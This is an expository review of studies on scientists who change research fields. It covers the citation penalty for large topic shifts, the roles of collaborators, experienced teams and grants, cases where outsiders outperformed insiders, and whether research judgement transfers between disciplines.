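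The most cited physicists were also choosier about collaborators. A collaborator's earlier success better predicted who would join their next topic than it did for the most productive physicists. Zeng and colleagues found similar differences between highly cited and highly productive researchers in chemistry, biology, computer science, social science and multidisciplinary journals.

Zeng and colleagues did not show that bringing old partners makes a move succeed. They measured how often other people cite each physicist's work as a whole, and did not compare new-topic papers written with and without old partners. Famous scientists may find it easier to persuade good colleagues to follow them. The data also don't show who suggested the new topic, so some physicists may have followed their collaborators.

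Past collaborators bring trust and shared interests, but unlike experts in the new field, they may know as little about the new subject as the researcher who invited them.

### Joining an experienced team

The largest study of teams and their knowledge of a topic, by Alnor, covers 992,519 biomedical papers published from 2000 to 2008 by teams of two to eleven people. Alnor estimated each paper's chance of being among the 5% most cited in its field and year, ten years after publication. The table compares teams one standard deviation below and above the average, with team size and total past publications held at typical values.

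| Measure of the team's past work | Low | High | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience (amount of work on the topic) | 3.2% | 7.5% | 133% |
| Specialisation (share of work on the topic) | 4.0% | 6.2% | 55% |

Experienced teams may also have better laboratories or better-known members. Alnor therefore compared papers that exactly the same people published together in the same year, some on topics they knew well and others on topics they didn't. Only 9,588 papers allowed this comparison. The odds of a hit were 109% higher with high experience than with low experience, and the corresponding figure for specialisation was 50%. If the chance of a hit starts at 3%, odds 109% higher raise it to about 6%.

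The results are encouraging for a newcomer who joins specialists, because a team's experience doesn't fall when an inexperienced member joins. This is partly because Alnor sums the members' past work. Alnor also tried using the members' highest value for each topic and their average. A newcomer lowers only the average. All three measures gave similar results, so the study can't settle whether a newcomer dilutes a team's knowledge.

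Among teams with equal experience in a topic, those with more past papers on other subjects did slightly worse. Suppose a team of specialists has a 5% chance of a hit, and an established scientist joins who has written as many papers as the whole team, none of them on its topic. The chance falls to about 4.5%, by a rough calculation from the published estimates. A team with the original number of past papers but a tenth of the experience in the topic would have a chance of about 2.1%.

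These figures come from comparing existing teams, so they don't prove that joining an experienced team has this effect. Such teams can choose whom to admit, and they probably prefer newcomers with a skill they need. The prediction also covers only the paper's success, not how much credit the newcomer gets or whether they could repeat that success without the specialists.

### Catching up

Time spent in a new field should help, because it builds experience. It also lowers the pivot size of each further paper, because more of the researcher's recent work is on the new subject. But a small pivot size only means that researchers are citing the journals they have cited lately, not that they have caught up with people who have worked in the field for decades.

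Alnor's estimates give a rough idea of how long a newcomer might take to catch up. Each doubling of experience is associated with about 30% higher odds of a hit, whether from two papers to four or from 20 to 40. Suppose a newcomer enters a topic on which a colleague has already written 32 papers, and both then publish four papers a year on it. They have the same total number of past papers, and neither has co-authors with experience of the topic.

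| Years after the move | Newcomer's papers on the topic | Colleague's papers on the topic | Newcomer's odds of a hit, compared with the colleague's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 36 | 57% lower |
| 2 | 8 | 40 | 46% lower |
| 4 | 16 | 48 | 34% lower |
| 8 | 32 | 64 | 23% lower |

The gap narrows quickly at first and then slowly, because the colleague keeps working too. This shape is partly an assumption, since Alnor expected diminishing returns and built them into the calculation. The table also leaves out anything useful the newcomer brings from the old field, and it uses estimates from comparisons between teams to describe how individuals change over time.

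### Moves that pay off over a career

Studies of whole careers often find gains from changing direction. Yu and colleagues found them for physicists, and de Rassenfosse and colleagues found them for biomedical researchers who shifted topics from one three-year period to the next. Similarly, Alnor reports that Chakraborty and colleagues (2015) found that the computer scientists with the greatest impact worked on diverse topics over their careers but concentrated on one or two fields at a time.

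Other studies in the same account find that variety hurts. Jamali and colleagues (2020) found that Australian professors of physics, chemistry and biology who spread their work more widely published less and were cited less. Abramo and colleagues (2019) found that an Italian professor's most cited paper usually belongs to the field in which that professor publishes most. These studies measure how widely a person's papers are spread, but don't separate people who work on several subjects at once from people who take them up one after another. Chakraborty and colleagues and de Rassenfosse and colleagues do, and in their data success goes with taking up different subjects over time.

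Researchers who concentrate on one area at a time can make career-level gains despite the pivot penalty. In a hypothetical example, three researchers each write 12 papers. A paper has a 6% chance of being a hit if the researcher knows the subject and a 3% chance if the subject is unfamiliar. A subject becomes familiar after two papers, and after six papers on it the good ideas start to run out, which lowers the chance to 4%.

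| Career | Chance of a hit for each paper | Expected hits |
|---|---|---|
| Stays with subject A, which is already familiar | Six papers at 6%, six at 4% | 0.60 |
| Six papers on A, then six on B | Six at 6%, two at 3%, four at 6% | 0.66 |
| A new subject for every paper | Twelve at 3% | 0.36 |

The second career shows a penalty when individual papers are compared, because the first two papers on B do half as well as the first six on A. Over the whole career, though, the person who moved did better than the person who stayed. A researcher who moves every time takes the entry penalty repeatedly and never gets the benefit.

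The advantage of moving depends on the old subject getting worse. If subject A had kept its 6% chance of a hit, the researcher who stayed would expect 0.72 hits and would do best. Mathematicians had a similar reason to move after Soviet colleagues crowded into their fields.

Studies of real careers are less clear-cut than this example. They mostly leave out researchers who changed fields, struggled and left, and successful researchers may simply be better at spotting promising topics, as de Rassenfosse and colleagues suggest.

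The evidence on when to move is similarly ambiguous. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* found that the most productive physicists switched less than others in their first dozen years and more later on. Waiting to switch could be a good strategy, since mastering one subject first may bring skills, a reputation and a secure job that make later moves easier. But people who have already succeeded may just be freer to follow their curiosity.

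Researchers have rarely measured the long-run return to a lasting change of field. They would need to follow everyone who moved, including those who went back or stopped publishing, and compare them with similar colleagues who stayed. Xiang and colleagues come close for doctoral students, but they could follow only students who enrolled at one university, and only for the start of their careers.

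### Grants and the direction of research

Grants could pay for the time, staff and equipment that a newcomer needs, but most support work close to what the researcher already does. Hill and colleagues linked papers from 2020 to grants from more than 600 funders and found that papers with larger pivots were less likely to have grant support. COVID-19 papers had less support than other papers at every pivot size. They find this natural, since a grant usually pays for a specific plan, and few researchers had planned to study a virus that appeared a few months earlier.

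Impact fell with pivot size among papers with a grant and among papers without one. This doesn't rule out that funding helps researchers change fields, because scientists often acknowledge a grant for their main project in a paper on something else, and that grant may have paid only for work on the old subject. Testing whether funding reduces the penalty would require looking at grants that researchers received in order to change fields.

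*The Elasticity of Science* (2020), by the economist Kyle Myers, examines how scientists respond when the US National Institutes of Health offers money for research on subjects it has chosen. "Elasticity" is economists' term for how strongly people respond to an incentive. Xiang and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that scientists tend to avoid large pivots even when substantial funding is available for a topic. Alnor groups it with two later studies, including one of British grant recipients, and concludes that targeted grants can temporarily draw researchers away from familiar areas.

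The evidence about careers suggests that a temporary shift is the least promising move. The researcher bears the initial penalty, then returns to the old subject before building up experience. If a funder wants people to change fields, long grants should therefore work better than short ones, and grants that pay newcomers to work with an experienced team should work better than grants to newcomers alone. These suggestions are inferred from studies of experience and expert partners, not from trials of such grants.

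Alnor instead agrees with the sociologist Jochen Gläser that the most effective way to promote research on a topic is to fund people who already work on it. This is sensible advice for a funder who wants highly cited papers soon and can find specialists with time to do more. It is less helpful when they are fully occupied, or when the topic is so new that it has hardly any specialists.

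## When newcomers do better than insiders

Large pivots reduce researchers' impact on average, but in some well-documented cases newcomers have done better than insiders. Outsiders have revived fields that lost a dominant scientist and solved problems that company laboratories could not. In machine learning, researchers who moved away from their earlier work after deep learning arrived received more citations per paper than those who continued it. Whether these cases contradict the pivot penalty depends on which researchers are compared.

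### Fields that lose a star

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested the physicist Max Planck's remark that new ideas win because their opponents eventually die. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61.

Azoulay and colleagues used PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, to find the papers closest in content to each one that a star had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life. They treated each resulting cluster, with about 76 papers on average when the star died, as a subfield. They then compared 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 whose star was still alive. To make the two groups alike, they chose starting papers from the same journal and year, with similar numbers of authors and citations, by stars of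 similar age.

After the star's death, former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, relative to the comparison group. Non-collaborators, who had never published with the star, published 8.6% more. This increase grew over time, and there was no sign of it before the death. It was modest, though. Non-collaborators wrote about 3.3 papers a year in an average subfield, so 8.6% is roughly one extra paper every three or four years.

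Those extra papers did unusually well:

| Citation rank among biomedical papers of the same year | Change in non-collaborators' papers |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% (too small to distinguish from zero) |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

Suppose non-collaborators would have written 1,000 papers, ten of them in the top 1%. After the death they write 1,086, almost 14 of them in the top 1%. If the nearly four extra top papers are all among the 86 additional papers, over 4% of those 86 are in the top 1%, compared with 1% of the rest. This is a rough calculation, since some of the gain may come from better papers by people who were already there.

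Most of the growth came from authors who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on literature from outside it. The number of papers that cited nothing from the subfield rose by about 14%, while the number that cited it did not increase.

Many of these apparently successful pivots were probably short moves. The subfields are so narrow that half of the pairs of subfields belonging to the same star have no paper in common. An author who was new to one subfield may have come from a closely related one and kept citing most of the same journals. Azoulay and colleagues got similar results when they counted work in any of the star's subfields as insider experience, so moves between those subfields don't explain the pattern. Even so, the authors they could identify were nearly all biomedical researchers in the United States, and possibly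 none of them crossed a disciplinary boundary.

Azoulay and colleagues infer that, while the stars were alive, the prospect of challenging a leading figure was enough to put outsiders off. The stars rarely controlled money or journals directly. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on a National Institutes of Health grant panel, and three others edited journals. Non-collaborators' papers also rose by about 13% after the death of a star with above-average citations, but by only about 4% after the death of a less cited one.

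The star's collaborators could also keep a field closed to outsiders after the death. Among the more cited stars, non-collaborators' papers rose by about 14% where few of the star's co-authors sat on grant panels, and did not rise where more of them did. These patterns are correlations, because the star's eminence and the co-authors' influence are not random, even though the timing of a death is close to random. Growth was also largest where the star's own line of work had been losing momentum, so some of these fields may have been ready for new people anyway.

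### Researchers who adapted to deep learning

In December 2012 a neural network called AlexNet made a breakthrough on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Over the next few years deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, displaced much of the older statistical work at machine learning's leading conferences. Bao and colleagues took 5,359 researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS between 2003 and 2012 and tracked their papers at both conferences until 2022.

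The study relates each researcher's yearly persistence score to the citation ranks of that year's papers within the same conference and year. The score is lower the further the new papers depart from the researcher's earlier ones. The analysis compares each person's results across years and adjusts for co-authors and the previous year's performance.

Before 2013, persistence was unrelated to citation rank. Afterwards, a ten-point higher persistence score was associated with a citation rank 1.77 percentile points lower and 0.28 more papers a year. By these estimates, a researcher whose score fell by 20 points would rise from the 50th citation percentile to between the 53rd and 54th, and would publish about one paper fewer every two years.

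The gain in citation rank from moving does not make up for the lost papers. When Bao and colleagues multiplied the number of papers by their average citation rank, the product still rose with persistence. Whether moving was worthwhile therefore depends on whether an employer cares more about a few well-cited papers or a steady output.

Prolific researchers changed direction more slowly. Each additional paper in one year was associated with a persistence score about 3.2 points higher in the next. Past citations mattered much less, as a citation rank ten percentile points higher was associated with a score only 0.15 points higher. Long-standing teams also changed direction less. Bao and colleagues note that this reluctance may be rational, because people who publish a lot have the most output to lose.

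The main rival explanation is that papers on unfashionable topics attract fewer citations whoever writes them. To test this, Bao and colleagues ranked papers only against others on the same topic from the same year. The loss from persistence shrank by about a fifth. The loss also remained when they measured persistence by topic, looked back only five years, or added papers from ICLR, a deep learning conference founded in 2013.

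Two other checks are less reassuring. In one, Bao and colleagues matched 926 pairs of researchers who looked alike before 2013 but differed in how far they moved afterwards. Those who moved less published 0.84 more papers a year, but their citation rank was about one point lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bao and colleagues attribute this to the test being crude, since it gives each person a single label for the whole decade.

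The other check concerns people who disappeared from the data. The number of researchers in the study publishing at the two conferences fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015, and the main impact estimates are based on 2,739 of the original 5,359. The loss from persistence would be slightly larger than estimated if the missing researchers had kept up their earlier impact, and it would vanish if they had had no impact at all. Bao and colleagues reasonably call the second assumption extreme, and they found that people who left mostly had weak records, whether or not they had been persistent before 2013. But researchers who switched to deep learning after 2013 and never got another paper accepted would also be missing, and the data cannot show how many there were.

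Everyone in this study had already published at a leading machine-learning conference, so it compares insiders who changed methods with insiders who did not. Switching to neural networks after years of using other statistical methods is a much smaller change than moving from biology, because much of the mathematics and the audience stay the same. Deep learning also spread unusually fast, with heavy backing from industry, and Bao and colleagues expect researchers to lose less by keeping their old methods where change is slower.

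### Specialists after the Soviet collapse

Evidence from mathematics seems to point the other way. Alnor reports that Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili (2019) compared generalists with specialists, defined as mathematicians who had published in only one category of the Mathematics Subject Classification. Generalists published more and had greater impact before the Soviet Union collapsed, but specialists did better on both counts afterwards, when Soviet mathematics quickly became accessible. Teodoridis and colleagues argue that specialists have the advantage when a field is changing fast, and generalists when it is changing slowly.

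If that held everywhere, machine-learning researchers who kept to their speciality should have gained after 2012. The difference is probably that Soviet theorems added to what specialists already knew, and specialists were well placed to understand and use them, whereas deep learning replaced methods that researchers had spent years mastering. Two episodes are too few to establish a rule, but one of Bao and colleagues' results fits this explanation. Researchers whose work before 2013 was already fairly close to deep learning published more afterwards than those somewhat further away (1.65 papers a year compared with 1.50), and appeared to change direction slightly less. Their speciality had become more useful, so they had less reason to leave it.

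A specialist may also have changed fields, like someone who dropped all their old topics in 2013 to work only on neural networks. Specialists can overtake generalists even while both groups do worse than before, as may have happened in the fields that American mathematicians left when Soviet newcomers arrived.

### Outsiders in problem-solving contests

*Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) examines 166 problems posted on InnoCentive, a website where companies offer prizes for solutions to scientific problems. The problems came from the laboratories of 26 companies, most of which had already tried and failed to solve them. Prizes averaged about $30,000. The companies judged entries without knowing who had sent them, so a newcomer's lack of reputation could not count against them. The companies accepted solutions to 49 of the problems.

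Jeppesen and Lakhani asked contestants to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far the problem lay outside their own expertise. Each additional point was associated with 3.3% higher odds of winning. The evidence is thin, since it comes from 320 contestants, of whom 39 had won, and the result is at the edge of statistical significance. It weakened further when Jeppesen and Lakhani excluded team entries. They also found that women, whom they treat as outsiders in a social sense, were more likely to win, but only seven of the winners in the sample were women.

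The contests are better evidence of how outsiders succeed than of how often they do. Nearly three-quarters of the winners based their entry at least partly on a solution that they or someone else had already developed. In one case, a physicist used electromagnetism to solve what a company had regarded as a chemical engineering problem. Winners also listed slightly fewer scientific interests than other contestants of similar standing, which suggests that they were specialists in other fields.

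Similarly, in the eighteenth century the British government offered a prize for a way to determine longitude at sea, and Isaac Newton expected the answer to come from astronomy. John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker, solved the problem with an accurate clock. He was an outsider to astronomy but knew a great deal about clocks.

Two features of the contests favour outsiders. Companies usually posted a problem because their own experts could not solve it, which excluded most of the problems that insiders are good at. Contestants also chose which problems to enter. On average, about 240 people read the details of each problem and only ten submitted a solution, so most people with nothing useful to offer dropped out before they could be counted as failures. A scientist who changes fields cannot drop out as easily, because they have to commit before they know whether their skills will help.

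### Surprising papers and selected successes

Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, used tens of millions of papers and patents to model which keywords and cited journals tend to occur together. They counted a paper as surprising if its combination was improbable under the model. Surprising papers were more likely to be among the 10% most cited, and tended to come from outsiders trained in distant disciplines. An earlier version, *Science and Technology Advance through Surprise* (2019), makes the stronger claim that most surprising breakthroughs occur when researchers from a distant field unexpectedly solve another field's problem.

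This is compatible with a large pivot penalty. At the hit rates that Hill and colleagues found, 1,000 papers with the largest pivots include 22 hits, and 1,000 with the smallest include 74. Suppose, for illustration, that 15 of the 22 hits were surprising, compared with five of the 74. Researchers who had moved a long way would then have written three-quarters of the surprising hits, even though their papers were less than a third as likely to be hits as insiders' papers.

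Shi and Evans start with breakthroughs and look at who made them. A scientist deciding whether to change fields instead needs to know how many of those who moved succeeded. Hill and colleagues' figures come closer to showing that, and in their data large pivots were even rarer among the most cited papers than among ordinary hits.

### Gains for the field and for the newcomer

A field can benefit from newcomers even if most of them end up worse off for joining it. The InnoCentive companies received about 1,640 entries and paid for 75. A company usually needed only one good answer and lost little from the failed entries. The contestants who did not win had spent an average of 33 hours on their entries.

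The researchers who entered a subfield after its star scientist died did not publish more papers or win more grants overall. Their work there replaced work they would otherwise have done elsewhere. The subfield gained highly cited papers and new ideas, but other subfields lost some of these researchers' attention, so Azoulay and colleagues decline to say whether science as a whole was better off. The results also don't show whether the entrants themselves were better off, because people who can write a top paper in a new subfield might have written one in their old subfield too.

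A newcomer can outperform the insiders and still suffer a pivot penalty. For example, a chemist with a 10% hit rate might move into a field where the average is 5%. If 7% of the chemist's new papers are hits, the chemist is doing better than the field's average, but their hit rate is three percentage points lower than before.

### When insiders' knowledge loses value

If newcomers do worse mainly because they lack knowledge that insiders have, the penalty should shrink when that knowledge becomes less useful. Suppose insiders have a hit rate of 6% and newcomers 3%, and the difference comes entirely from insiders' knowledge of the field. If a new method makes two-thirds of that knowledge obsolete, insiders' hit rate falls to 4%. The gap narrows from three points to one, although newcomers' work is no better than before.

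To do better than insiders, newcomers need something the insiders lack. The physicist in the InnoCentive contest had it, and so did researchers who already understood neural networks in 2012. An upheaval or an urgent new subject is not enough by itself. Among researchers who published on COVID-19, those who had moved furthest from their earlier work did worst.

Researchers also have trouble telling when their knowledge is losing value. Bao and colleagues estimated the citation penalty for persistence in each year and found almost none from 2013 to 2015. The penalty then grew unevenly, and by 2022 a persistence score ten points higher was associated with a citation rank about 2.8 percentile points lower. The yearly estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that early movers published fewer papers straight away, while their gain in citations took several years to appear. Anyone who waited for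 citation counts to prove the value of moving would have started learning the new methods years after the field began to change.

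## Whether research taste carries over between fields

Scientists who change fields bring methods, sources and research taste, which is the judgement they use to choose problems, approaches and experiments likely to produce good results. If taste carries over, an established scientist has an advantage over a new graduate even when both know equally little about the new subject. If it doesn't, much of the scientist's experience stops being useful after the move.

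Taste consists of several abilities, and some may carry over better than others:

- **Choosing a problem**, also called problem selection, such as deciding that a puzzling side effect of a drug deserves three years of work.
- **Designing a test**, such as finding an experiment whose result would differ depending on which explanation of the side effect is right.
- **Predicting the result**, which saves time on experiments that are unlikely to work.
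- **Judging other people's work**, including which papers to trust and which proposals to fund.
- **Knowing when to stop**, either because the question is answered or because the approach is failing.

No large study has measured directly whether taste transfers, for example by comparing scientists' choices of problem before and after a move. Indirect evidence from small experiments with scientists, forecasting studies and studies of grant reviewers suggests that skill in designing and interpreting tests carries over between neighbouring fields. In the few cases studied, specialists predicted results no better than other academics. Judging which ideas are promising seems to depend more on knowing the field. Very little evidence covers choosing problems or knowing when to stop.

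### General skills and local knowledge

Schunn and Anderson (1999), in *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, distinguish facts, which people can state, from procedures, which show in what people do. For example, a biologist may know the fact that a certain enzyme stops working at high temperatures and follow the procedure of changing only one thing at a time in an experiment. The procedure works in any experimental science, including psychology, where the fact is useless. Singley and Anderson (1989) theorize that skills transfer to the extent that the old and new tasks both use them.

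Some general procedures still fail in a new field because they depend on knowing facts about that field. Schunn and Anderson's example is the rule, proposed by Kulkarni and Simon in 1988, that scientists should investigate surprising phenomena. To be surprised, a scientist must know what to expect. A physicist new to neuroscience might be struck by cells that fire when a light goes off, though neuroscientists have known about them for decades. Schunn and Anderson also cite a 1985 finding by Schoenfeld that people's success with general rules for solving mathematical problems depended on how much mathematics they knew.

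Local facts matter even more for far transfer, which means using a skill learned in one domain in a very different one. Chess is a standard example of expertise that ought to transfer badly. It has too many possible moves for general search strategies to help much, so strong players rely on recognising good positions from experience, and few things outside chess resemble those positions.

Schunn and Anderson argue that scientists cannot rely heavily on recognition, because discovery by definition involves novel problems. But much about a new research question can be familiar. A chemist may sense that an untried reaction will produce an unusable mixture, because similar reactions usually do. The more a scientist's taste consists of this kind of recognition, the less of it will carry over to a new field.

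### Designing and interpreting a test

To separate general skills from specialised ones, Schunn and Anderson gave the same research problem to three groups. The first was four psychology professors who specialised in memory, and the second was six professors of social or developmental psychology. The two groups had published similar numbers of journal articles, averaging 41 and 36, but the specialists averaged about 20 publications on memory and the others 1.5. The third group was 30 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University, whom Schunn and Anderson divided by their scores in a mathematics test.

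Participants had to test two theories of why people remember things better when they spread out their study sessions. The first is that each session ties a memory to the surroundings and mood of the moment, so spaced sessions create more links, one of which is likely to match the conditions of the memory test. The second is that the mind uses the gaps between encounters to estimate how long it will need a memory, and forgets more slowly when the gaps are long.

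Participants designed experiments on a computer by setting six variables, such as the time between sessions, the delay before the test and the type of test. They predicted the results, then saw results simulated by a mathematical model of memory. They could repeat this for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. The simulated results contradicted the theory about surroundings and mood, and mostly fit the other theory.

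| | Memory specialists | Other psychologists | Students with higher maths scores | Students with lower maths scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the theories while designing experiments | 100% | 100% | 64% | 6% |
| Broke general rules for choosing values, on average | 0% | 0% | 38% | 33% |
| Justified a conclusion by opinion alone | 0% | 0% | 39% | 33% |
| Ran an experiment in which all scores were extremely high or low | 0% | 17% | 14% | 25% |
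| Drew correct conclusions about single variables | 94% | 82% | 78% | 73% |
| Average number of experiments | 2.8 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 5.7 |

The first three rows cover general skills, and the non-specialists matched the specialists on all three. On a combined index of ten general skills, the two groups of professors scored almost the same, and both scored far above the students. Students with higher maths scores did only slightly better on this index than other students, so Schunn and Anderson conclude that the professors' advantage came from research experience and not from general reasoning ability.

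The other psychologists also sensibly allowed for what they didn't know by keeping their experiments simple, usually comparing two values of no more than two variables. Half of the students tried to vary more than four variables at once. The memory specialists ran complicated experiments too, but they knew enough to interpret them.

On an index of three skills specific to memory research, the specialists scored far above everyone else, and the other psychologists did no better than the students. Specialists more often varied the type of test, because they knew that results in memory research often depend on it. They also chose study gaps and test delays of similar length, which mattered under one of the theories. Non-specialists often failed to do this.

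These differences affected the answers. All four specialists correctly concluded that the theory about surroundings and mood was wrong. Far fewer of the non-specialists, including the other psychologists, reached that conclusion, even though they had the right general habits, took about as long and ran more experiments.

With so few professors, the apparent equality in general skills is uncertain. If only 80% of non-specialist psychologists had a particular skill, all six members of a group would still have it about a quarter of the time. The professors' large lead over the students is much more certain.

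The study also made transfer easier than it usually is. Schunn and Anderson chose an unsolved, jargon-free problem that participants could investigate with the experiments available. They acknowledge that scientists also need knowledge of earlier theories and experiments, which this task did not test. The computer also listed the relevant variables, which a newcomer to a real field would have to identify.

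Schunn and Anderson argue that cognitive and social psychologists effectively work in different domains, since they attend different conferences and publish in different core journals. A move between the two might count as a large pivot if measured by the journals cited. But both groups had learned to run controlled experiments on people and to analyse them in similar ways. The results therefore apply more to scientists who move between subjects with a shared method than to someone like a mathematician who takes up laboratory work.

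In an earlier experiment, summarised by Schunn and Anderson, Schraagen (1993) asked participants to design a study of what people taste when they drink Coca-Cola. Psychologists from other areas planned as systematically as specialists in the senses, and both groups imagined how the study would run and added detail in stages. But other specialists rated the specialists' designs as much better. The non-specialists' designs were logical but unlikely to work for practical reasons.

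This fits the memory experiment. Experienced researchers who move to a neighbouring subject can still plan a sound test, but they don't know what tends to go wrong. This gap is less serious than not knowing how to plan, because a colleague who reads the design can often point out the practical problems.

### A problem from a distant discipline

The closest thing to a test of far transfer among scientists is an experiment by Voss, Tyler and Yengo (1983). Participants imagined that they ran the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture after several years of poor harvests, and explained how they would raise production. They included political scientists who specialised in the Soviet Union, political scientists who worked on other regions such as Latin America, chemistry professors, and undergraduates taking a course on Soviet domestic policy.

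Both groups of political scientists spent a long time working out what the problem was before proposing a few abstract solutions. The chemists, like the undergraduates, spent little time defining the problem and offered many concrete solutions. Only the Soviet specialists supported their proposals with long chains of argument. On these measures, the chemists' years of research gave them no visible advantage over the undergraduates.

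Political scientists who worked on other regions approached the problem as the specialists did, but could not argue for their solutions at the same length. General habits therefore carried over within the discipline, but detailed reasoning depended on knowing the Soviet Union.

The chemists' result isn't strong evidence that scientific skill never transfers to distant fields. As Schunn and Anderson point out, the chemists may have had the relevant skills but lacked the knowledge to use them. The task was also closer to policy-making than to chemistry, because they had to write a plan without testing it or getting feedback. They might have done better than the students if they could have run trials on a few farms.

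For someone thinking of changing fields, however, it makes little practical difference whether a skill is missing or unusable, because a skill that needs local knowledge is of little help until the newcomer has acquired that knowledge. If the skill is only unusable, an established scientist should improve faster than a new graduate as they both learn. Voss and colleagues' experiment cannot show whether this happens, because it tested each person only once.

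### Predicting results

Researchers choose which experiments to run based partly on what they expect to happen. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked academic experts and non-experts to forecast the outcome of an experiment in which people did a tedious task under 15 conditions. Some conditions varied the pay per unit of work, and others used psychological methods of motivation.

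The experts' average forecast was close to the actual results. Individual experts varied in accuracy, but those in one field were no more accurate than those in another. Experts with more experience of the kind of situation studied, higher academic rank or more citations did not forecast better either.

As a group, the experts made forecasts that were closer to the actual numbers than the non-experts' were, but they were no better at ranking the 15 conditions by effectiveness. Suppose three treatments raise output by 20, 22 and 25 units. Someone who predicts 10, 12 and 15 is far off on every number but ranks the treatments correctly. Someone who predicts 20, 23 and 22 is much closer on average but picks the wrong treatment as the best.

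For research taste, ranking experiments correctly often matters more than predicting the size of their effects, because a scientist who has time for only one of three experiments needs to know which is most promising. DellaVigna and Pope found that academic expertise gave no advantage at ranking, so newcomers lost little by lacking it.

*Expertise and Prediction Accuracy* (Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues, 2026), a German study, found a similar pattern for specialists. It first surveyed 3,133 people about whether the government should spend more on schools. Some respondents learned the current spending per pupil, some could look it up, and some got no information. The study then asked 127 economics professors and about 6,200 members of the public to predict the survey answers.

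In the group that received no information, 77% supported more spending. The professors predicted 65% on average and the public 47%. The professors were also better at predicting how the information would change people's answers. Their advantage was largely unrelated to whether they specialised in the economics of education, and Grewenig and colleagues attribute it to general forecasting skill.

That skill seems to lie partly in how people use information. The professors mostly described reasoning from principles or drawing on what they knew, while 57% of the public relied on intuition. One group of the public learned that 78% of people had supported more spending in a similar survey in 2019. Their average prediction rose only from 47% to 53%, although the 2019 figure was almost exactly right. An experienced researcher who can use relevant earlier results could therefore have an advantage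 in a new field, if they can find those results.

Both studies were about how people respond to pay, persuasion or information, which all academics have some experience of. Many of the forecasters also had training in economics or a related subject. Forecasting how a protein will fold or how a neural network will respond to a change in its training may depend much more on years of watching similar cases. The finding that specialists have no advantage may therefore apply only to questions about ordinary human behaviour.

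DellaVigna and Pope also found that the average of the experts' forecasts was more accurate than 96% of the individual ones. Averaging helps because guesses that are too high and too low partly cancel out. Before running an expensive experiment, a newcomer can ask several colleagues what result they expect and average their answers. The average is likely to be more accurate than the forecast of any one colleague, including the most eminent.

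### Judging other people's work

Reviewers of grant proposals often disagree widely, but they do have some skill at judging them. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, studied more than 130,000 research grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants with better review scores led to better results, even after allowing for the applicants' past publications, grants and institutions, so the reviewers evidently saw something in the proposals beyond the applicants' records.

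Testing whether reviewers can do this outside their own area is harder, because organisers usually give proposals to people who know the subject. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, avoided this problem by assigning reviewers at random. They ran a competition for early ideas on hormone-related disease at an American medical school. Each of 142 researchers gave 15 of the 150 proposals a score out of ten, without knowing who had written them.

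Boudreau and colleagues measured the distance between a reviewer and a proposal by comparing the proposal's medical subject terms with those of the reviewer's publications. Pivot size is based on the same kind of comparison, but between a researcher's past work and their own next paper.

Reviewers gave higher scores to proposals further from their own work. The most distant reviewers scored proposals about 0.9 points higher than the closest reviewers did, which is about half of the typical variation in scores that remains after accounting for differences in proposal quality and reviewer generosity.

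Boudreau and colleagues' explanation for the lower scores is that experts notice more problems. Scores changed steadily with the distance between a proposal and the reviewer's own work, and the pattern didn't depend on the reviewers' seniority. If reviewers had instead been marking down competitors, scores should have dropped especially sharply for the closest proposals.

The distant reviewers differed from the experts mainly in giving higher scores. Their scores were no more scattered, so adding more distant reviewers would not correct the error. If newcomers judge their own ideas in the same way, they will think too many of them promising. This is an extrapolation, since people may judge their own ideas differently from other people's, but it is one possible explanation for the low average impact of papers that follow large pivots.

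If generosity raised every score equally, the best proposals would still come first. But when Boudreau and colleagues ranked 150 proposals using only the scores of the reviewers closest to each proposal's field, proposals moved an average of 32 places from their positions in the ranking by all reviewers. Two unrelated rankings would differ by about 50 places. Some of the movement is ordinary disagreement, since the expert ranking rests on fewer scores. But when they removed some of this noise, the two rankings of the strongest proposals moved further apart, which suggests that the experts were seeing real differences.

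The experiment could not show which reviewers were right, because nobody knew how good the proposals were. Reviewers gave lower scores to the most novel proposals, with no detectable difference by how far they were from the subject, so the experiment did not support the idea that outsiders are more open to unusual ideas.

In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), the economist Danielle Li estimated the quality of grant applications to NIH committees, each of which assesses applications in a particular area of medicine. An earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), explains the method. Applicants often submit work that is almost finished and publish it whether or not they get the grant. Li therefore matched the titles of almost 100,000 applications to papers that the applicants published soon afterwards, and counted how often other researchers cited them. This gave a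 measure of quality for rejected applications as well as successful ones.

Li treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. The committees had both permanent and temporary members, and the permanent members had more influence. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. In the 2013 draft, each additional permanent member who worked in the applicant's area raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as a substantial improvement in the application's quality would have.

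Close reviewers therefore favoured their own area, but they were also better at telling good applications from bad ones. According to *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, excluding them would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%.

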